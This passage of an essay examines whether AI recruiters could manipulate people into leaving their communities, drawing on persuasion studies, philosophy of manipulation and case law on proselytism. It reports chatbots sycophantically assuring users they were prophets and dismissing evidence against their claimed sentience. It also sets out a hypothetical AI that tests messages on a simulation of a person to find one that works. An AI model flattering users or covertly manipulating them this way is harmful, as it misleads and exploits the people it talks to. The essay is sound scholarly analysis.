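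These rates are strong evidence against the idea that AI persuasion is nearly irresistible. Even if Parsi's agent had won over half of the people who replied, which nobody has shown, it would have converted fewer than 1% of those it texted. Most people avoided its influence by not answering. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher whom Myers and Rosenbluth interviewed, expects it will be very hard to get people to engage with such chatbots at all outside experiments.

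The people who do engage may talk much longer and more openly than they would with a human canvasser. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, says that 10–20% of those who reply keep talking for at least an hour. One woman told the agent about coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never shared with anyone. She knew she was talking to a "digital assistant", though most states do not require campaigns to tell people this. Campaigns can read the transcripts, and one vendor scores each voter from 0 to 100 on how strongly they support the candidate. A recruiter could use the same method to find the few members of a community who are ready to leave.

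Vector trained its agent in deep canvassing, a technique based on long and sympathetic listening. In the *Science* experiments, models told to use deep canvassing were less persuasive than models given the simplest instruction. But those conversations averaged nine minutes, and the technique might work better over an hour. CBS News gives midterm figures for contact but not for votes won, so they do not show whether the technique worked better there.

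People can also defend themselves to some extent. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that participants who received a short general warning before an AI tried to change their views were harder to persuade. But a warning doesn't guarantee protection. The participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew they were talking to an AI, and it still shifted their views.

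### Asking an AI about changing religion

An AI doesn't have to win people's attention when they come to it for advice. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested what 20 models say to someone who is thinking of changing religion. A simulated user told each model that they had belonged to one religion all their life but now felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts. The researchers, most of them at Brigham Young University, covered 14 categories, including atheism and agnosticism. This gave 182 possible changes (14 × 13) and, across the 20 models, 3,640 answers.

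Another AI scored each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its scores agreed well with those of six people on a sample of 28 answers. For each religion, the team compared J, a model's average score when the user wanted to join, with L, its average score when the user wanted to leave. They defined a model's asymmetry as the average size of the gap between the two:

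asymmetry = average of |J − L| over all 14 religions

A model that encouraged or discouraged every change equally would score zero, but none did. On average, the models encouraged people to join Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism more than to leave them, and did the reverse for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Anthropic's models tended to discourage changes of any kind, while the others tended to encourage them. Grok 4.20 treated religions most unequally.

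Treating religions differently is not necessarily unfair. When a simulated Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned that former members report finding it psychologically very hard to leave. A careful human adviser might well say the same. A model may also reasonably mention that a religion does not seek converts. The researchers take no position on whether the differences in treatment amount to bias.

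The audit measured answers, not their effect on people, so it does not show that AI has reached any of the three grades. It matters for a framework of many communities because a small preference in the answers could add up without anybody trying to recruit. Suppose 1,000 members of each of two communities ask an AI about moving to the other, and half of each group would go if the advice were neutral. If a slight preference raises one figure to 52% and lowers the other to 48%, one community gains a net 40 people from the other. This could happen every year without either community doing anything that a guarantor could call aggression.

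The tests were also quite artificial. Each user sent a single message with no personal history, whereas someone really considering such a change might talk to the same AI for months.

### Changing a life

Joining a new community means changing where you live, who your friends are or what you do all week, and the opinion experiments didn't measure changes of that kind. Religious recruitment by humans gives a better idea of how hard it is to persuade people to make them. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies, for *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). Many people then believed that the church brainwashed its recruits.

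Barker (2011) recalls working from a complete list of British members, conducting interviews that usually lasted eight hours or more, and living in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. BRIN, a collection of British religious statistics, lists Barker's questionnaires from 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend. Studying members alone would have missed everyone who said no.

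Most people said no. A review of the book in The Spectator (1984) describes workshops where recruiters never left guests alone and lavished attention on them. In Liverpool, someone told Barker she had a beautiful nose. Of the people who got as far as volunteering for a two-day workshop, 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

Even that 4% came from people who were interested enough to volunteer. A summary quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie* gives somewhat different workshop figures, and adds that fewer than 1 in 200 of those who ever visited a Moonie centre were still in the movement two years later. *Psychological induction into the large-group*, a separate study of the church's 21-day workshop programme, found that 71% of participants dropped out after the first two days and 9% eventually joined.

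If an AI tripled the church's results, as it tripled the canvassers' pennies, it would keep 12% of workshop volunteers. There is no good reason to expect the same multiple for such a different decision, but the calculation shows that an AI could be far better than any human recruiter and still lose most of the people it spoke to.

It is also unclear whether the AI's main strength, making as many as 37 factual claims in a quarter of an hour, would help. In the 21-day programme, the people who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who dropped out late. This suggests that the ties a recruit would leave behind matter a good deal, and factual claims do not change those. An AI might instead offer companionship, or pick out lonely people for human recruiters to befriend. Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, but ten minutes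 of empathy would do little to replace a family.

Average effects may also hide the cases that matter most to a community. A lasting shift of about 2 points could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that 1 person in 50 moved from one end of the scale to the other while nobody else moved. Barker's figures look more like the second pattern, since the workshops left most people where they were and completely changed a few. Researchers would need to follow individuals for years to find out whether AI does something similar.

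Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied moral judgments, which are closer to people's deeper commitments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 young adults in Hong Kong judged situations such as a manager promoting an underqualified relative. A chatbot then argued for a stricter or more lenient view. On a nine-point scale, judgments that began lenient became stricter by about 1.3 points, and judgments that began strict became more lenient by about 0.4. Both changes were still there two weeks later.

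The title of that paper seems too strong. People can rate a scenario differently without having changed their values, and the sample was small. The chatbot always pushed extreme ratings towards the middle, and such ratings tend to move that way anyway if people answer a little differently the second time. The researchers report checks that rule this out, but a larger study that pushed people in random directions would be more convincing.

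In documented cases, chatbots have also contributed to drastic changes in people's lives. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 cases, collected by the Human Line Project, in which long conversations made users very confident in outlandish beliefs. Reports have linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, describes an AI assuring users that they were prophets or divine beings, and the users then built more elaborate identities on its answers. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), one user developed a new form of mysticism while writing stories with a chatbot. Another user presented articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted the chatbot's claims to be sentient, and the chatbot dismissed the evidence.

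A few of these experiences have led to something like a community. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes online groups devoted to "spiralism", whose members share a sense of spiritual emergence and digital awakening. These groups are the closest AI has come so far to drawing people into a new group, though nobody seems to have measured how many people joined because of their chatbot conversations, or how many stayed.

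These cases show that AI can help transform some people's beliefs and identities, but not that it can convert most people, let alone that it is nearly irresistible. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, and even a thousand times the documented number of spirals would be a tiny share of that. But the chatbots in these cases mostly seem to have encouraged beliefs that the users were already developing. An AI that set out to recruit, chose its targets and had a real community waiting for them might succeed considerably more often.

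Longer experiments have not yet settled much. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week trial of chatbot use that found no significant effects from the kinds of conversation the researchers assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have differed from the others to begin with. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) lists gradual drift in a user's values and goals among the risks researchers can observe only over long periods. Four weeks is probably too short to observe such drift, and few people change their religion or move to a new community within a month of first hearing about it.

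## When persuasion stops producing real consent

The case for free recruitment assumes that the people who move have decided to move. But a sincere desire to move doesn't show that the choice was free, because someone else may have arranged for the person to have that desire. Philosophers have proposed several tests for distinguishing manipulation from persuasion, and some legal scholars would treat the worst interventions on other people's minds as wrongs comparable to assault. The tests give the same result for an honest pamphlet but conflicting results for the kinds of recruiter that AI makes possible.

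### The ban on engineered wants

Nozick's model does not allow you to imagine people who are bound to want to live in your world, such as willing slaves, because you and they would be unequal, since you created them. Without this ban, you could give them as little as you liked, and competition would no longer ensure that they receive as much as they contribute.

The ban also covers inhabitants who most want to live with a certain kind of person and will do whatever that person says. Nozick expects people to find more loopholes and proposes to close each with an extra clause. He says there is an intuitive reason to exclude such wants, apart from the trouble they cause for his argument, but he doesn't explain it. Presumably the reason is that when a master designs a slave to love slavery, the slave's choice is really the master's.

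When a want would come from causes such as conditioning, Nozick forbids only what you *know* will follow. He says that forbidding everything that does follow would be too strong, and explains, "If he doesn't know about it, he can't exploit it." This is sensible, since all wants have causes, and a rule against caused wants might leave nobody to populate the model. Nozick objects to someone using knowledge of the causes to gain an advantage.

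He also lets you imagine inhabitants who already accept some general principle, such as equal shares for all, even if that principle suits you.

### A recruiter who can predict the answer

Nozick never applies this condition to recruiters. In 1974 he had little reason to, because a preacher who wins over 4 listeners in 100 knows that a few people will probably come, but not which ones. Suppose an AI reads everything you have written, builds a simulation of you, tries messages on it until one makes it agree to move, and then sends you that message. Whoever runs this system has sent you a message knowing that it will make you want to move, which is what Nozick forbids in his model.

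The individual messages need not be especially good. Suppose that each would win over 4% of people like you, and that your reaction to one is independent of your reaction to the others. The chance that at least one of n messages would work on you is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.04)ⁿ

This comes to 50% for 17 messages and 98% for 100. A recruiter who had to send you all 100 would annoy you long before the end, but one with an accurate simulation of you could test them on it and send only the most persuasive. The real chance would be lower, because someone who is unmoved by ten invitations is probably attached to their home community and will resist the eleventh too. Nobody has shown that an AI can simulate a person this well. A cruder version of the method, in which a second model picks the most promising of several drafts, already works.

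The recruiter is not exactly like Nozick's imaginer. The imaginer makes people from nothing, while the recruiter works on someone with a history and existing loyalties. The imaginer is also certain of the result, but a recruiter may be only 70% confident that you will come, and it is unclear whether that counts as knowing.

A more serious difficulty is that a predictable choice can still be a real one. A teacher who shows a student a proof knows that the student will believe the theorem, and nobody would call this engineering the student's mind. Yet a version of Nozick's condition for recruiters, read literally, would stop the teacher too. This breadth is harmless in the model, where you can simply imagine different inhabitants, but in the real world it would rule out a lot of honest argument.

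Unlike the simulating recruiter, the teacher could not have got the same result for a false theorem. The equivalent test for recruiters is to compare how often people accept when the community would suit them with how often they accept when it would not. Suppose a human preacher wins over 8% of the people whom the community would suit and 2% of those it wouldn't, and the audience contains equal numbers of each. A convert then has an 80% chance of being suited to it (8 ÷ 10). If a simulating recruiter wins over 98% and 95%, the chance is only 51%, barely better than picking people at random.

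These numbers are invented, but they suggest a more reasonable version of Nozick's condition. A recruiter may know in advance that you will accept, so long as your acceptance still depends on whether you have good reason to.

### Five recruiters

Suppose that Anna teaches in a small religious village, and that a larger and richer community wants her to move there. It could use any of these recruiters:

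- The pamphleteer leaves an honest leaflet at her door. It describes the schools, the wages and the high rents, and she can read it whenever she likes.
- The advertiser shows her a film of families eating outdoors at dusk, with beautiful music and almost no information.
- The false friend spends months getting close to her because the community pays for it, and then suggests the move.
- The briefer is an AI that openly recruits for the community. In a quarter of an hour it gives her 37 facts, all true and all in favour of moving, and it answers every doubt with several more.
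- The simulator is the AI just described, which tries out messages on a model of Anna and sends her the one that works.

Nobody threatens her, and only the false friend clearly deceives her.

### What might make influence manipulative

Many philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that this idea fits hypnosis and subliminal advertising, at least as popularly imagined. But taken literally, it misses guilt trips and nagging, whose victims do think about what to do. It would also miss the briefer and even the false friend, because Anna reasons with both of them. If the idea covers every non-rational influence instead, it counts the advertiser's music as manipulation, but also graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

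The philosopher Massimo Renzo avoids the dilemma by arguing that manipulators use your reasoning instead of bypassing it. On his account, they deliberately interfere with your efforts to respond to your reasons. This describes the false friend well, since Anna reasons sensibly from the false belief that the friendship is real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are many kinds of reasons, such as moral, prudential and subjective ones, and that the account is hard to assess until someone specifies which kinds matter.

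In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Sunstein describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". His earlier *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) describes it as influence that does not sufficiently engage or appeal to that capacity. The two definitions are close, but the briefer may meet only the later one. It engages Anna's capacity to reflect almost constantly, but arguably fails to respect that capacity because it gives her no time to finish a thought.

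Another approach focuses on whether the influence is hidden. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Elsewhere they describe a hidden influence as one you are not consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The simulator fails this test unless it tells Anna about the simulation. The false friend hides a motive rather than an influence, and some philosophers have extended the test to cover hidden motives.

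Critics reply that nagging and peer pressure are manipulative even though everyone can see them. A defender of the hidden-influence test can say that once you notice pressure, you can weigh it like anything else. That seems too optimistic, since Anna might know that the film's music is there to move her and still be moved.

Susser and colleagues' definition also requires the influence to exploit a weakness. The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. In The Guardian's *Why we need a right not to be manipulated* (2025), Sunstein lists some weaknesses that nearly everyone shares. People care too much about today, dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and can attend to only a few things at once. The false friend exploits Anna's loneliness, if she is lonely, and the simulator will exploit whatever works.

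It is less clear whether the briefer exploits a weakness. Anna can't keep up with the briefer, but nobody else could, and she can't keep up with a good doctor either. If every limit on what people can process counts as a weakness, then almost all expert advice exploits one.

The philosopher Robert Noggle argues that manipulators induce mistakes. In his 1996 account, beliefs should be true, emotions should fit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the decision. To manipulate people is to try to make them fall short of these ideals. His 2025 version adds another mistake, which is acting against one's own better judgment under pressure. By this standard, the false friend gives Anna a false belief about the friendship, and the advertiser may give her a warmer feeling than what she has learned warrants. The briefer may draw her attention away from the drawbacks of moving.

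Philosophers disagree about who decides what counts as a mistake. Suppose a preacher frightens Anna with hell. If the standard is the preacher's own beliefs, a sincere preacher does nothing manipulative. If the standard is the truth, the guarantor must work out whether hell exists before it can rule on the sermon, but the framework is supposed to let communities live together without an authority that settles such questions for everyone.

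You could also ask whether Anna would stand by her decision if she knew exactly how the recruiter had persuaded her. The philosopher Alan Strudler has a similar idea when he describes manipulation as influence that works "only because the person is unaware" of how it works. Anna wouldn't mind the leaflet, and probably wouldn't mind the film. She would be horrified to learn that the community had paid her friend. If she learned that she had received message number 83 of 100, she might be furious, or she might say that the message told her something she needed to know.

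This test doesn't require deciding which religion is true, but a skilled enough recruiter can defeat it. Someone who can change what Anna wants can probably also change what she is willing to forgive, and a devout convert may thank the false friend for a lie she believes saved her soul. The recruiter has less influence over the answer Anna would have given before anyone approached her, but a devout villager might have refused in advance to hear any evidence against her faith, however good. The philosopher Sarah Buss adds that people often have no reason to reject manipulation, because falling in love usually involves quite a lot of it.

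Even a clear finding of manipulation wouldn't entitle the guarantor to use force. In a 2025 book, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because people constantly use mild forms of it to put one another at ease. Most philosophers think it is, but still allow exceptions, such as tricking a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. The guarantor needs a narrower category of influence that wrongs people seriously enough to justify force.

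### Wrongs against minds

The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argue that the law protects people's bodies thoroughly but their minds only partially. They propose a right to mental self-determination, which would include freedom from "mental manipulations" and from severe interference by the state or anyone else. They also outline a new criminal offence for severe interventions on other people's minds. Douglas and Forsberg (2021) present the proposed right as the mental counterpart of the right to bodily integrity, which requires doctors to get your consent before operating.

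The comparison with assault is useful because assault can wrong someone without leaving them worse off. A surgeon who operates on you without consent has wronged you even if you recover and feel better than before. Similarly, a recruiter could wrong Anna by tampering with her wants even if she ends up happier in the new community. Her happiness might answer the complaint that moving was bad for her, but it would not excuse the tampering.

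In *Protecting Minds* (2026), the philosopher Douglas defends a similar right and describes its limits in more detail. The right protects people against some actions that change their mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons for and against the change. The obvious example is altering someone's brain without consent, but Douglas also includes some psychological methods, such as subliminal images and loot boxes in computer games, which reward players at random.

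One of Douglas's two arguments for the right is that people own themselves, and therefore own their minds. The defence of recruitment started from a similar premise, that members do not belong to their community. If Douglas is right, Anna's mind doesn't belong to the recruiter either. The guarantor could then act against some recruiters on her behalf without accepting that the village has any claim to keep her. That would answer the argument from rights more directly than any appeal to the village's empty school.

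But the right would cover few of the five recruiters. On a natural reading, it would not cover the false friend, because Anna responds to reasons but has a false belief about one of them. Fraud describes that wrong better, and Nozick's minimal state already protects people against fraud, although paid friendship is not a typical case of fraud. Repeated showings of the film might amount to conditioning, but one showing hardly would. The simulator's case depends on what it sends. A fact about the new school would work through Anna's judgment, but a phrase that happened to set off her grief for her mother might not.

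| Recruiter | Bypasses reason | Hidden | Exploits a weakness | Induces a mistake | She would object on learning how | Violates a right over her mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pamphleteer | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Advertiser | Partly | Mostly not | Perhaps | Perhaps | Probably not | Only if it conditions her |
| False friend | No | The motive is | Often | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
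| Briefer | No | Only what it leaves out | Disputed | Perhaps | Unclear | Probably not |
| Simulator | Depends on the message | Yes, unless disclosed | Probably | Depends on the message | Quite possibly | Depends on the message |

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a single test. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, so a guarantor should look for that right and ignore the label. Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, accepts a moral right against manipulation but warns that a general legal right could be vague and too broad. He would start by banning the worst practices, such as hidden terms that cost people money, which he likens to theft. In the Guardian article he adds that lawmakers should be cautious in politics. Recruitment probably calls for at least as much caution, since it often concerns religion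 as well as politics.

### True facts that nobody has time to check

The briefer is harder to judge than the false friend or the simulator, because Anna can see what it is doing and everything it tells her is true. She still has trouble using the information properly, because it gives her a new fact about every 24 seconds. If each took five minutes to check, she would need about three hours to check a 15-minute conversation. She also cannot answer it, since it meets any objection she raises with several more new facts.

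The selection makes this worse. Suppose 60 facts count in favour of moving and 60 against, all equally important. If Anna drew 37 of them at random, the chance that all would favour moving is less than one in 100 billion. So if she treats the briefer's facts as a fair sample, the case for moving will look overwhelming. If she remembers that a recruiter chose them, she should conclude only that there are at least 37 good things to say about the new community, and probably as many about her village. But she still won't know which facts are missing.

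True statements can deceive. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein describes a seller who deceives a naive buyer without lying, by saying that a house has needed no repairs for ten years when it will clearly need plenty in the next six months. If the briefer's operators intend Anna to believe that the move has no serious drawbacks, they are deceiving her in the same way. But perhaps they only want her to move, and have trained the AI to say whatever gets people to move.

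The philosopher Claudia Mills's description fits this better. She says a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Another philosopher, Michael Klenk, thinks influence is manipulative if the influencer doesn't care whether it reveals real reasons to the target. This would cover many AI recruiters without our having to decide whether an AI has intentions. But it has the odd consequence that two recruiters could give Anna exactly the same 37 facts, and only one would be manipulating her.

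The opposing view is that none of this is troubling, because being convinced by more and better evidence is what reason is for. If Anna moves because she has learned 37 true things about the new community, she is better informed, and a rule against the briefer would mainly keep her ignorant. Everyone relies on doctors and encyclopedias for evidence they cannot check. Nozick himself warns in his preface that strong arguments may convince his readers, and says that "Only the refusal to listen guarantees one against being ensnared by the truth." A guarantor that silenced the briefer would impose that refusal on Anna.

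The village has also been giving Anna selected facts since she was a child. If selected truths undermine her consent to leave, it is hard to see why they do not undermine her consent to stay. A related defence of nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards an option, is that some influence is inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that you cannot avoid bumping into people on a crowded train, but this does not entitle you to push a rival for a job out of the door on purpose. That reply works against someone who excuses deliberate influence because accidental influence is everywhere, but it does not help the village, whose elders chose what to teach Anna as deliberately as the recruiter chose what to tell her.

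The opposing view is right that evidence should be able to change Anna's life, and that neither its quantity nor its source justifies suppressing it. It is less convincing about whether the briefer's evidence is better. The AI that beat the elite debaters had no advantage over them when limited to human length and speed, so its wins may have come largely from presenting more material in less time, not from better arguments. Accuracy also seemed to matter less than volume, which would be strange if listeners were simply weighing good evidence.

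The briefer would have produced 37 favourable facts about almost any community. A prosecutor always argues for guilt, too, but a jury can still learn from the trial because it also hears the defence and has time to think. The briefer's bias might do just as little harm if Anna could take the list home, look some of it up, and ask her priest, her sister or an AI that argues for staying.

Her consent therefore depends more on what happened before she acted than on what the briefer told her. If she signs a contract for a house in the new community at the end of the conversation, she has agreed to something she had no chance to examine. If she moves three months later, after hearing the best case for staying, her decision is at least as good as most decisions to change one's life, and much of the briefer's immediate effect will probably have worn off by then. A recruiter who pressed her to sign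 that evening, or tried to keep her from hearing a reply, would be much closer to taking her consent than winning it. A recruiter who left her free to check would not become an aggressor just because nobody in the village could answer the briefer's case.

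## How law has treated missionaries and foreign propaganda

In 1987, an appeal court in Crete upheld the conviction of Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness who had called on Georgia Kyriakaki, the wife of an Orthodox cantor, and talked to her about religion for ten or fifteen minutes. The judges relied partly on their finding that he had analysed passages of scripture so skilfully that she could not challenge him, "for want of adequate grounding in doctrine". Kyriakaki testified that she had not understood parts of what he said very well and that it had not influenced her beliefs.

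Courts and governments have decided for centuries when to stop a persuader. Some of their rules depend on the method used, some on the listener's position, and some on whether the message crosses a border. The Cretan judges came close to describing a persuader with superhuman ability, but none of these courts or governments had to deal with one.

### Witness and improper proselytism

Greek law made it a crime to try to undermine the beliefs of someone of another religion by inducements, by fraud, or by taking advantage of their "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety". The dictatorship of Ioannis Metaxas introduced the offence in 1938. Police arrested Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, more than sixty times. By his count, which the government did not dispute, police arrested 4,400 Jehovah's Witnesses between 1975 and 1992, and courts convicted 208 of them.

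Kokkinakis took his case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg and won by six votes to three. *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993) recognises a right to try to convince one's neighbour, since without it the freedom to change religion would probably mean little in practice. It distinguishes bearing witness, which the law must allow, from improper proselytism, which a state may punish. The judges' examples of impropriety, taken from a 1956 report for the World Council of Churches, were offering material or social advantages, putting improper pressure on people in distress or need, and using violence or brainwashing. They left the Greek statute standing and declined to define impropriety in general. Kokkinakis won because the Greek courts had repeated the words of the statute without showing what he had done wrong.

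The judgment is most naturally read as allowing someone to be much better at arguing than their listener, though it doesn't directly discuss the question. One of the facts in the Greek decisions was a skilful analysis that Kyriakaki could not challenge, and the majority held that none of those facts showed improper means.

Judge Martens, who agreed that Kokkinakis should win but wanted to go further, criticised this part of the conviction. He wrote that the Greek courts' reasoning made it a crime to proclaim your faith to anyone with less religious experience or mental capacity than you. He also thought that a state which must be neutral between religions has no standard for judging whether a conversion is proper. He hesitated to criminalise even "spiritual coercion", because it is hard to distinguish from intensive teaching. Judge Pettiti would have allowed proselytism that is "not respectable"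 but prohibited coercion and manipulative techniques.

Judge Valticos dissented in the other direction. He saw Kokkinakis as a specialist in conversion who had picked an ideal victim. He considered a systematic campaign to convert people an attack on their religion, even if it was peaceful. Two other dissenters objected to methods meant to "entrap someone and dominate his mind".

Martens's argument from neutrality applies even more strongly to a guarantor, which has to keep the peace among communities that disagree about nearly everything. But he also relied on the principle that everybody is capable of deciding their own fate. That was reasonable to assume of a cantor's wife and an elderly man with some booklets, but a superhuman persuader would make it doubtful. Valticos's description of the case seems overwrought as an account of Kokkinakis, though it would fit such a persuader rather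 well.

The rule against inducements would cause trouble in a framework where communities bid for members, since a higher salary is a material advantage. The churches had good reason for their rule, because someone who professes a creed to get a scholarship probably doesn't believe it. That reason doesn't apply to someone who openly joins a community for its wages. A guarantor could keep a narrower rule against exploiting desperate need, but a general ban on inducements would end most of the bidding.

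### Officers and airmen

Five years later, the same court heard the case of three Greek air force officers, all Pentecostals, who had tried to convert their subordinates and some civilians. The court accepted the officers' convictions for approaching the subordinates but not those for approaching the civilians. CESNUR, an Italian centre for the study of new religions, published the judgment with a commentary as *Larissis* (1998).

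The officers had not threatened the airmen or offered them anything. One airman said he felt obliged to join the discussions because the officers outranked him. Another described about 80 conversations that bothered him, although they were always polite. The court reasoned that military rank makes it hard to rebuff a superior or walk away, so what would be a harmless exchange of ideas between civilians can amount to harassment in the armed forces. It found that the airmen had been under some pressure "even if this pressure was not consciously applied".

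One of the civilians, Anastassia Zounara, seems to have had a much worse time. Her marriage was breaking down, and the officers told her that the devil possessed her and her children. The court still found no improper pressure, and took her eventually cutting all ties with the officers and their church as evidence that she had been free to do so. By this standard, a person's distress or suggestibility matters less than whether they can end the conversation without repercussions.

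The third airman, Nikolaos Kafkas, testified that nobody had pressed him and that he had started the discussions himself. The Greek courts did not believe him, and the European court concluded that he "must have felt to a certain extent constrained". The danger in the rule is that once judges may overrule a convert's own account, a community that has lost a member can always claim that the member was under pressure without knowing it.

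Even so, the *Larissis* precedent transfers to AI better than most. An AI that schedules your shifts, decides your benefits or manages your mother's medical care has power over you much like an officer's over a subordinate, and you might well hesitate to stop it when it starts to recommend another community. A court applying the rule could compare the two relationships without first deciding whether an AI has intentions.

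The Greek government later said, in a statement that Lexploria reproduces, that no one had been prosecuted or convicted in similar cases since the judgment.

### Weakness and allurement

In 2001, after the killings and suicides in a sect called the Order of the Solar Temple, the French parliament passed the About-Picard law, which punishes anyone who fraudulently abuses another person's ignorance or weakness. It protects minors, people made vulnerable by age or illness, and people in a state of "psychological or physical subjection" caused by serious or repeated pressure or by techniques that can alter their judgment. The abuse must also lead the victim to do, or fail to do, something that seriously harms them. In 2024, parliament made it a separate offence to put or keep someone in such subjection if this seriously damages their health or leads them into a seriously harmful act.

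The clause on subjection is important because it covers people who were not weak until the persuader made them so. It is probably the closest existing law comes to an offence of overpowering somebody's mind. But the requirement of serious harm excludes converts who are content, healthy and solvent. It also means a court must decide, for example, whether giving your inheritance to a monastery harms you, and a guarantor could hardly answer that without taking a side on religion.

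Two Indian state laws covered a narrower list of methods, banning conversion by force, fraud, and inducement or "allurement". The Supreme Court of India upheld them in *Rev. Stainislaus vs. State of Madhya Pradesh* (1977). India's constitution protects the right to "propagate" religion, which the judges read as a right to spread a religion's tenets by explaining them, but not a right to convert another person. They reasoned that purposely setting out to convert someone impinges on that person's freedom of conscience.

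This seems mistaken, because freedom of conscience protects your ability to make up your own mind, and someone who explains their religion in the hope that you will adopt it leaves that ability intact. Almost everyone who explains a religion to strangers hopes to persuade some of them. The court's second argument was that forced conversions cause public disorder, which states may prevent. ThePrint reports that former Supreme Court judge R. F. Nariman has called for the court to revisit the decision, because many later state laws rely on it.

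Manish (2022), in *Evaluating India's New Anti-Conversion Laws*, describes how statutes passed since 2000 go beyond those the court upheld. In the opinion piece *6 years*, D'Souza (2026), a critic of these laws, reports that 13 states have them and that there have been thousands of arrests, and complains that the court has still not ruled on a challenge filed six years earlier.

Chhattisgarh's assembly passed the latest of India's state anti-conversion laws in March 2026. It allows life imprisonment for mass conversions. A group representing tribal Christians has challenged it. Their petition, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court issues notice on plea against Chhattisgarh anti-conservation law*, says the law counts the promise of a "better lifestyle" as allurement and treats "glorifying one religion against another" as a forbidden inducement. People who want to convert must declare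 it in advance, and officials publish their names, present religion and intended religion on a website and on local notice boards. The law exempts a return to one's "ancestral religion" but does not define the term. Penalties can be higher if the convert is a minor, a woman or a member of a disadvantaged caste or tribe.

A guarantor could learn a good deal from this history. A ban on conversion by force or fraud has come to cover ordinary preaching, and it now favours conversions in one direction. The public notice also burdens converts, who have to announce their decision to the neighbours most likely to resent it. Each change took only a slightly wider definition of an improper method.

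### Mutua and Thiessen on unequal religions

The Kenyan-American legal scholar Makau Mutua thinks that concentrating on method misses a larger injustice. In *Proselytism and Cultural Integrity* (2004) and related essays, he argues that human rights law treats religions as competitors in a fair market, when many of them never set out to compete. Christianity and Islam seek converts everywhere, but the indigenous religions of Africa generally don't seek them at all. Missionaries arrived there alongside colonial governments, and schooling and advancement often depended on the mission. Religion in these societies was also closely tied to family, law and the land, so a people that lost its religion lost much of its culture. Mutua appeals to the right of peoples to determine their own future, and concludes that the right to proselytise needs limits where the two sides are so unequal.

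The Canadian philosopher Elmer Thiessen defends missionaries in *The Ethics of Evangelism* (2011). He sees no reason to single out religion for disapproval when people also try to persuade one another all the time in politics and commerce. He thinks you can respect someone's dignity while trying to convert them, and proposes fifteen criteria for doing it ethically, such as being truthful, being sensitive to the listener's culture, and avoiding physical and psychological coercion. In the criterion that deals with Mutua's problem, he accepts that some imbalance of power is unavoidable but condemns missionaries who exploit it.

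Much of Mutua's complaint fits within Thiessen's criteria. If a child could get an education only at a mission school, the missionaries had power over the family similar to an officer's over an airman. You can object to that on the child's behalf without claiming that the culture had a right to survive. Kukathas denies that any culture has such a right.

Thiessen and Mutua still disagree about cases where nobody depends on the missionaries but one side is far better at winning converts. Thiessen's approach permits the missionary work as long as the missionaries behave well, while Mutua's gives the weaker people some claim to protection. Thiessen's approach seems better to me for human missionaries, because the alternative is to decide for other people which arguments they are fit to hear. But Mutua's description of a contest that one side never prepared for fits fairly well when a village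 faces an AI recruiter and has no comparable AI of its own.

### Propaganda between states

States have mostly avoided treating foreign persuasion as aggression. The main exception was a 1936 League of Nations convention on the use of broadcasting in the cause of peace. Its members promised to stop broadcasts from their territory that incited people in another member's territory to act against internal order or security. They also promised to stop broadcasts that incited war, or that damaged international understanding with statements the broadcaster knew or should have known were false.

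These rules apply to the sender's own government, which makes sense because that government can most easily stop the broadcasts. They also do not restrict honest persuasion. But Nazi Germany, Italy and Japan did not join, so the convention did not bind the governments it was most needed for. Britain, France, the Netherlands and Australia withdrew from it in the 1980s.

The International Court of Justice gave the standard test for unlawful intervention in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had armed, trained and financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that intervention is wrongful when it uses coercion to influence choices a state is entitled to make freely, such as its political, economic and cultural system. By this test, supporting the contras was intervention, but cutting off aid, sharply reducing Nicaragua's sugar quota and imposing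 a trade embargo were not. It is hard to see how a persuasive broadcast could be coercive enough if an embargo by the world's richest country was not. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an expert group's account of how international law applies to cyber operations, accordingly distinguishes coercion from persuasion and propaganda.

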